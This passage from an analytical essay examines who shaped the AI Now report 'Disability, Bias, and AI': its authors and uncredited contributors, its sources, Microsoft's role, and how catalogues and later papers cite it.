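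Morris explains in the column that standard ways of anonymizing data may fail when very few people share a condition. She gave an example in a podcast interview, Radical AI's *Ability and Accessibility in AI with Meredith Ringel Morris*. About one American adult in 50,000 has ALS, a disease that takes away control of the muscles, so the Seattle area would have only a few dozen cases. If researchers interviewed twenty of these people and published only their age group and gender, someone could probably still identify them. People with rare conditions therefore have a reason to withhold their data, and they remain missing from the datasets.

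The report relies on Morris's work with Anhong Guo and others for a broader claim that there are "countless examples" of AI systems "known or strongly suspected" to work badly for disabled people. Guo and colleagues proposed that researchers identify where AI may fail disabled people, test whether it does, build datasets to measure the failures, and develop new methods where existing ones fall short. Their paper deals mostly with the first step, going through face recognition, speech recognition, search engines and other systems and suggesting which groups each might fail. They cite evidence for some of these failures, but many are hypotheses, which they say is why they write "may cause" and "is likely". "Strongly suspected" describes such a list fairly, but "countless examples" makes the evidence sound more settled than it was.

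Guo and colleagues also warn that a self-driving car may not recognize a wheelchair user as something to avoid, and they compare this with the Uber crash in Arizona. Whittaker and her co-authors make the same comparison just before they cite Guo's paper. AI Now had used the crash in 2018 to make a different point, so Morris is a plausible source for the link with wheelchairs. Jutta Treviranus is another, since she had tested driving models with footage of a wheelchair user before either text appeared.

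Another of Morris's papers, written with Danielle Bragg and others, supports the report's criticism of sign language technology. Morris and her coauthors write that developers have reinvented systems for recognizing American Sign Language for years, and that the systems fail largely because Deaf people had no part in designing them. In the Radical AI interview, Morris complained about news stories on apps that translate 26 individual signs. She said nobody would be impressed by a French translation app that knew 26 words.

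Morris's research mostly provides evidence of particular failures, while Alper's supports the report's general objection to technical remedies. After making that objection, Whittaker and colleagues quote a 2018 *Pacific Standard* article in which Alper wrote that attempts to include disabled people mainly through technology "rarely take into account" how culture, law, policy and technology itself can also exclude them. The report applies her point to AI bias. The article's title is a question about whether technology can really "give voice" to disabled people, and the reading list includes her 2017 book on mobile communication and disability.

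Bennett's paper with Os Keyes appears in the discussion of automated autism diagnosis. Whittaker and colleagues first describe a Stanford tool in which people tag certain behaviors in videos of children and algorithms predict autism from the tags. When the Stanford team tried the tool in Bangladesh, the taggers did not speak the children's languages, so the predictions depended less on verbal interaction and more on behavior such as eye contact than in the team's American studies. Whittaker and colleagues find this troubling, although they concede that its effect on the number of wrong diagnoses is an open question.

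Bennett and Keyes had described a similar problem with race and gender. A diagnostic tool depends on what doctors know about people who already have a diagnosis. If those people are mostly white and were assigned male at birth, the tool may classify a child who behaves differently as not autistic and keep the child from getting support. The result looks objective, which makes it harder to dispute. A larger dataset of past diagnoses would not solve this, because it would contain the same bias.

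Hendren's essay "All Technology is Assistive" appears less prominently, as further reading in the note on Katherine Ott. Hendren's main known contribution is the opening presentation she gave with Mills. The AI Now report cites Whittaker and West for *Discriminating Systems*, the study of bias they wrote with Kate Crawford.

AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2021) describes Bennett, one of the eleven authors, as a disabled scholar who was then a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University studying power, disability, design and accessibility. Morris said on the same podcast that she does not identify as disabled, though close relatives have experienced disability. The report does not say whether any of its authors are disabled.

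### Four authors without work in the notes

The notes cite nothing by Kaziunas, Rankin, Rogers or Salas. Kaziunas attended the workshop and co-wrote AI Now's 2018 and 2019 annual reports, so she knew the institute's arguments about bias well. Rankin also worked on the 2019 annual report. Her book *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018) is on the disability report's reading list, in the part about AI bias and large technical systems. The list includes many other works of history, which Rankin or Mills, both historians, could equally well have chosen.

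Rogers and Salas are the least documented. The title page and the list of participants give their affiliation as NYU, with no department. They may have joined the project through the Center for Disability Studies, since its two founders are among the few other NYU participants from outside AI Now, but the list does not confirm this.

Their absence from the notes is poor evidence that these four contributed little. Citations point to people who have already published on a subject, and they don't show who drafted a report, checked its sources or compiled a reading list. Any of the four could have written more of the text than the authors it cites.

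### Contributors who are not authors

Ten of the twenty participants who did not become authors wrote or co-wrote something the report cites. Some are easy to miss. Matt Huenerfauth and Microsoft's Mary Bellard, for example, co-wrote the sign language paper, but the note names only Bragg, followed by "et al."

Crawford and Treviranus also worked on the text, and the first footnote thanks both for "generous edits and suggestions." Besides *Discriminating Systems*, the notes cite a paper Crawford wrote with Rashida Richardson and Jason Schultz on how civil rights violations by the police affect the data used in predictive policing. *Disability, Bias, and AI* uses that paper to explain how past discrimination gets into the data that AI systems depend on.

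Treviranus had concluded from her tests with the backward-moving wheelchair that standard data analysis follows "the middle," which represents the majority. Whittaker and colleagues go further and write that "no amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem." That is one of the strongest claims in the report, and two rounds of informal testing with footage of one person cannot establish it. Footage of many people moving backward in wheelchairs might well have corrected this mistake, but other people would still move in ways nobody had thought to film.

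Guo and colleagues take a more moderate position than Treviranus. They agree that a system may treat disabled people as outliers even when the data includes them, but they see this as a reason to look for new methods as well as better data. The report cites their paper three pages before Treviranus's story and does not discuss the disagreement.

Karen Nakamura contributed the idea of the reverse Turing test, in which a person has to convince a machine that they are human, instead of a machine having to convince a person. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, are a familiar example. Nakamura argues that such tests can stigmatize disabled people by judging them not to be human.

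The examples that follow in the report come largely from the research of Morris, one of its authors, though the idea that connects them came from someone who was not an author. Morris and her colleagues had found that smart assistants do not recognize the speech of some people with ALS. She also worked with Kathryn Zyskowski and others on a study of disabled people who do small paid tasks online. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk sometimes rejected these workers because they could not pass a CAPTCHA or worked more slowly than average. Guo and colleagues explain that platforms treat unusual timing as a sign of spam, but a worker may be slow because of a screen reader, a motor impairment or dyslexia.

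Nakamura also complicates the report's account of self-driving cars by suggesting that missing footage is only part of the problem. She writes that human drivers constantly hit wheelchair users they failed to notice, so the people who train a car's vision system may overlook them too.

The chapter on work begins with Jim Fruchterman's criticism of hiring software. In a report for the nonprofit Benetech, he and Joan Mellea wrote that HireVue's method "massively discriminates" against people whose disabilities affect their face or voice. Whittaker and colleagues add the more basic objection that no scientific evidence connects facial features or tone of voice with competence at a job, so software that treated disabled applicants like everyone else would still be judging all of them by a meaningless measure.

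Keyes did not attend the workshop, according to the list, but co-wrote two of the works the report cites. One of them, written with Katta Spiel and others, criticizes technologies that train autistic children to behave more like other people. Keyes contributed more to the report's argument about autism than several people on the title page did. This is normal, since citing someone does not make them a co-author, but it makes the list of authors a poor guide to where the ideas came from.

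### Microsoft and the criticism of technology companies

Microsoft helped convene the workshop and employed Morris, but the report that came out of it is critical of companies like Microsoft. Whittaker and colleagues write that only about five American companies have the computing power, data and staff to create AI at scale, and that these systems ultimately serve those companies' interests. They argue that making developers' tools accessible to disabled programmers would not change this, because the companies would still control the tools.

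They also criticize Microsoft by name. On page 25 they list it with Amazon, Google and Facebook as a seller of AI services, "in most cases without disclosing to whom." On page 22 they complain that marketing promises disabled people benefits from AI that often fail to appear. The first example in the note is a 2018 post on Microsoft's official blog titled "Using AI to Empower People with Disabilities."

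Still, "Disability, Bias, and AI" criticizes Microsoft less than its competitors. It devotes a long paragraph to Amazon's warehouse software, which sets how fast people must work, and criticizes Amazon again for selling facial recognition to the police. It also criticizes Facebook for failing blind users. Microsoft appears only in a list and a footnote. Guo and colleagues, who all gave Microsoft Research as an affiliation, were more direct in one respect, because they mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down after it began producing hate speech. "Disability, Bias, and AI" cites their paper but leaves out Tay, possibly because the example is not about disability.

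One remark, which defends employees but not their employers, suggests that the authors had colleagues in the industry in mind. They write that technology for disabled people is often a "fringe concern" inside large companies, then add in parentheses that many of the employees who work on it "are sincere, and do much with limited resources." That description fits Morris, who led Microsoft Research's Ability team, and several other people at the workshop.

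The report's use of Morris's column is better evidence that Microsoft did not control the argument. Morris warned about privacy but also praised efforts to collect data directly from disabled people. She gave the example of VizWiz, a set of thousands of photographs taken by blind people, with their questions about them, and called it "a step in the right direction." Whittaker and colleagues cite the column for its warning and do not mention VizWiz. A company that wanted to promote better datasets as the answer would probably not have chosen that emphasis.

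Microsoft's staff clearly influenced which subjects the report covers, through Morris's research and by helping to organize the workshop. There is little sign that the company softened the conclusions. However, "Disability, Bias, and AI" does not state who paid for the workshop or whether anyone reviewed the text on Microsoft's behalf, so its mild treatment of Microsoft may still reflect the company's influence.

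### Catalogues and later citations

Microsoft Research lists the report in the company's own series as MSR-TR-2019-38. Its record names all eleven authors in their original order but omits their affiliations, so a reader can't tell that only one of them worked for Microsoft.

The same page includes a talk by Morris and Natasha Crampton from Microsoft's 2020 Ability Summit, "Our Responsibility: Disability, Bias, and AI." According to the opening of its description, Microsoft's AI has tremendous potential to empower disabled people and is "already delivering on that promise." This resembles the kind of marketing the report criticizes, although the description later acknowledges problems of fairness.

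The Social Science Research Council, an American research organization, has two entries for the report on one of its websites. One lists all eleven authors correctly. The other lists only Whittaker, Alper, Kaziunas, Morris and "College, Olin," which is Hendren's employer, Olin College, entered as a person's name. Hendren, Mills, Bennett, Rankin, Rogers, Salas and West are missing. Software probably caused the mistake. The title page runs names and institutions together, and a line break separates "Sara" from "Hendren, Olin College." The summary in the faulty entry, but not in the correct one, also contains a stray "1," the number of the report's first footnote, which suggests that the text came straight from the PDF.

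Recent papers credit the report in different ways. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of disability inclusion in organizations that make AI products, lists only the AI Now Institute as the author. *ABLEIST* (2025) lists ten of the report's authors, followed by "et al." For that study, researchers had six language models generate 2,820 conversations about job candidates. All six models produced harmful descriptions of disabled candidates, for instance as symbols of diversity or resilience, and four widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of these descriptions.

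Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, use the same ten names and "et al." They also add the numbers 8 and 11 after "AI Now Institute," like a journal's volume and issue numbers. They cite the report as part of "growing evidence" that AI models are biased and perform badly in tasks related to disability. The report contains no original testing, so its evidence on that point comes from the researchers cited in its notes. In both papers "et al." replaces only West, whose name comes last alphabetically once Whittaker's is moved to the front. West is now one of AI Now's two directors.
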